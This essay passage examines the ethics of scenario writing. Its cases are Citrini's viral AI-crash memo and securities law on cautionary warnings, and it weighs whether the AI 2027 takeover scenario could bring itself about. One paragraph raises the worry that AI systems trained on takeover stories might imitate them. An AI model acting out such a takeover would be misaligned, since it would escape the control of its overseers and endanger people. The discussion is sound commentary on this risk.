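Philosophers of language have studied the related question of when a speaker can deny having communicated something. In *Insinuation, Common Ground, and the Conversational Record*, Elisabeth Camp (2018) looks at people who communicate something off the record so that they can disown it later. If a tenant complains and her landlord replies that "accidents happen in old buildings", both of them may know it is a threat. If she accuses him, he can say that he was talking about the wiring. The denial works even if she doesn't believe him, because his words do have an innocent meaning and she can't make him admit to the other one.

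In *On Deniability*, Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou (2023) distinguish two advantages such a speaker may have. He has *deniability* if his denial would make it unreasonable for his hearer to keep thinking that he meant it, and what they call *untouchability* if his denial would make it unreasonable for her to act on that belief. The landlord may have only untouchability. The tenant still has good reason to believe that he threatened her, but she would be unwise to take him to court over a remark about old buildings.

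A scenario writer describes something alarming in plain words but says in advance that she is not predicting it. This can make her hard to hold responsible, even if her denial isn't believable. If she sold a company's shares short, betting that their price would fall, and then published a memo describing the company's ruin, readers could reasonably conclude that she expected the fall or hoped to cause it, despite her disclaimer.

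Citrini's denial is much more credible than that. In January 2026 the firm had told readers it found "few reasons to be bearish on the US economy". After the sell-off, Van Geelen said that his firm's own portfolio wasn't designed for a financial crisis, according to Oninvest. In June, Citrini (2026) was still "medium-term bullish" in *Macro Memo*. Given this evidence, it is unreasonable to insist that the firm was secretly forecasting a crash.

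Citrini would contradict its statement that the memo was not a prediction if it later took credit for predicting a crash. The firm often reminds its readers of past successes, such as having said in early 2024 that the memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Micron would do well, and it could add the memo to that list if there is a crash in 2027.

### What American law expects of a warning

American courts have had to decide when a warning protects the person who gives it. The prospectus for bonds that financed Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City stated a belief that the casino would earn enough to pay its debts. When the casino didn't, bondholders sued. In 1993 a federal appeals court ruled against them because the prospectus had also warned of specific dangers, including the casino's unusual size and lack of an operating record. The judges added that a general warning that investments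 carry risk would not normally have been enough.

Congress wrote a similar rule into the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. If a company identifies a statement as a forecast and attaches "meaningful cautionary statements" about the important things that could make it wrong, investors can't successfully sue over it when it fails. Standard wording that would fit any company doesn't count as meaningful. A warning can also fail because it is out of date. In 2015 another appeals court let investors go ahead with a suit against the audio company Harman International. Its general warnings about sales didn't mention the outdated inventory that investors said it already had.

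The Act wouldn't protect Citrini, which was writing about other people's companies. In private lawsuits, it covers companies that file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, people acting for them, and certain others such as underwriters, and only for statements about those companies. It doesn't apply to cases that the Commission brings, or to some statements, including those that companies make when they first sell shares to the public. Investors who sued Citrini would still have to prove fraud, and it's hard to see what the fraud would have been.

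The Act's drafters faced the same problem as scenario writers. They wanted companies to talk about the future without using a standard sentence to escape blame. "A scenario, not a prediction" is boilerplate in their sense, because it would fit any scenario. In a line Greenberg quotes, Citrini added that it was certain some of the events wouldn't happen, but it didn't say which.

A meaningful caution would have told readers what the crisis depended on, such as computing power staying cheap however much companies use, displaced workers not finding comparable jobs, and falling prices not leading other people to spend more. Flight and Krugman attacked the scenario on roughly these points. A trader who read these assumptions on Sunday night could have judged for herself how likely each one was.

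A probability in the preface would also have helped. According to a summary of van Geelen's interview on Odd Lots' *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026), he gave the scenario a 10–15% chance. The summary gets the memo's date wrong, so the figure may be wrong as well. If it is right, including it would have let readers know that he thought the crisis unlikely but far from negligible.

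Several courts have held that good enough warnings protect a company from liability even if its managers didn't believe their own forecast. Ordinary morality is stricter, since a list of assumptions doesn't make a scenario writer's insincere "best guess" honest.

### Can a forecast of disaster help to cause it?

Saffron Huang, a researcher on the societal impacts of AI at Anthropic, has argued that *AI 2027* is presented in a way that makes its scenario "more likely to come to pass", whatever its authors want. *Hyperstition*, an essay about predictions that bring themselves about, quotes her remark. Huang objected to the scenario on social media shortly after it came out, then discussed it with her friend Jessica for Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. She said that the authors "make a big deal of their credentials" in forecasting, which gives people who haven't thought much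 about AI the illusion that the events are practically inevitable.

The authors said they hoped the scenario wouldn't happen, but Huang complained that they said so in a footnote inside an information box. They also wrote near the end that the scenario was a forecast and not a recommendation, which she thought left readers asking what the authors wanted instead.

She makes two accusations, and the footnote helps with only one of them. If readers wrongly think that the authors regard doom as inevitable, or welcome it, a clearer statement would correct them. Huang has a fair case here, because the story seldom shows where somebody could have acted differently. Jessica suggested that the authors could have marked each turning point and said what a government or company might do there. Huang also disliked being shown a precise line on a graph while being told that the margin of error was enormous,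 because readers will remember the line.

The scenario could be accused of making disaster more likely even if every reader understood it. The people who read AI forecasts include those who build, fund and regulate AI, so a forecast can affect what happens. By contrast, Jessica pointed out that a prediction about the next pope can't affect the result, because the people betting on it don't choose him. Huang gave the example of venture capital, where investors fund whatever everybody is excited about, and the money then helps it win. Jessica mentioned the theory that Hillary Clinton lost in 2016 partly because forecasts of her victory persuaded some supporters to stay home, though she admitted that this was an explanation after the fact.

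Kokotajlo accepted part of the charge in his jasmi.news interview. He was seriously worried that AI companies would put the scenario in investor presentations, raise more money and go faster. He also expected them to cite it when cutting corners on safety, by pointing to China or a less careful rival. He said this "does keep me up at night a bit".

His first defence was that the companies would be rationalising, since they already want to go fast and would find another excuse without *AI 2027*. His second was that the public needs to know where AI is heading. If a bus is going towards a cliff, he said, it would be silly to keep quiet for fear that the driver might accelerate.

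The first defence is slightly at odds with the second. If a scenario can't change what AI companies do, it's unclear why it would change what anyone else does. Kokotajlo can plausibly answer that the companies had made up their minds and the public hadn't. Huang reported that he told her he didn't expect to influence events very much, and she thought he was underrating himself. She was probably right, since the vice president has said he read the scenario. But more influence would make both the good and the bad effects larger, and nobody in this dispute has measured either. A friend of Huang's who works in AI safety told her the scenario was depressing, while other readers may have gone into AI safety because of it.

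Jasmine Sun, the host of jasmi.news, suggested that because AI systems learn from text on the internet, a system that has read many stories about AI taking over might imitate them. Kokotajlo agreed that companies should keep the scenario out of the training data. But he said that if you found raccoons living in the machinery of a moon rocket, you should take them out and still not get on the rocket. If a company's AI is safe only when it hasn't read the wrong story, the company has a much bigger problem than the story. This argument rightly puts most of the responsibility on the company.

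When Huang asked for something positive, Kokotajlo told her that recommendations would come later, and that people would understand them better once they had seen where things were heading by default. She wondered why the team hadn't waited and published the two together. The recommendations, published as *AI 2040: Plan A*, took fifteen months. Until then, readers had a detailed account of how everyone might die and no comparably detailed plan from the same people for avoiding it. The new scenario centres on a treaty, which meets one of Huang's main objections, that the first had very little in it about people coordinating.

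### After publication

Authors can't foresee every effect of a scenario, but they can respond to the ones they see. Jessica guessed that if an event in *AI 2027* didn't happen on time, its authors would say the general trend still fit their story. In fact, they published an unfavorable score, added a note about their dates, and tried to get newspapers to correct their mistakes.

Most of this reached people who already followed the project. Sun wanted a running list, placed beside the story, of each new finding that had changed the authors' minds, such as the trial in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. The list would help someone who first opens the scenario in 2027 and doesn't know that the authors have published several updates elsewhere.

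Authors' responsibilities after publication depend on what they claimed. Both teams should correct mistakes about the real world, such as a wrong figure for an existing company's debts. A team that called its story a best guess should also say when the story is no longer its best guess, and date the change. It should leave the old wording in place, because quietly rewriting a forecast destroys the evidence of how good it was.

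Citrini has no forecast to update, but it knows that many people took its memo for one. The memo was free, and Linas says 16 million people read it on X. The firm's more cheerful view in June appeared in a post for paying subscribers. Citrini could easily add a dated line to the top of the free memo saying what it now expects for the economy.

Citrini could do the same for the companies it named. When ServiceNow publishes its real results for the third quarter of 2026, it could put them next to the invented headline about that quarter, whichever way they turn out.
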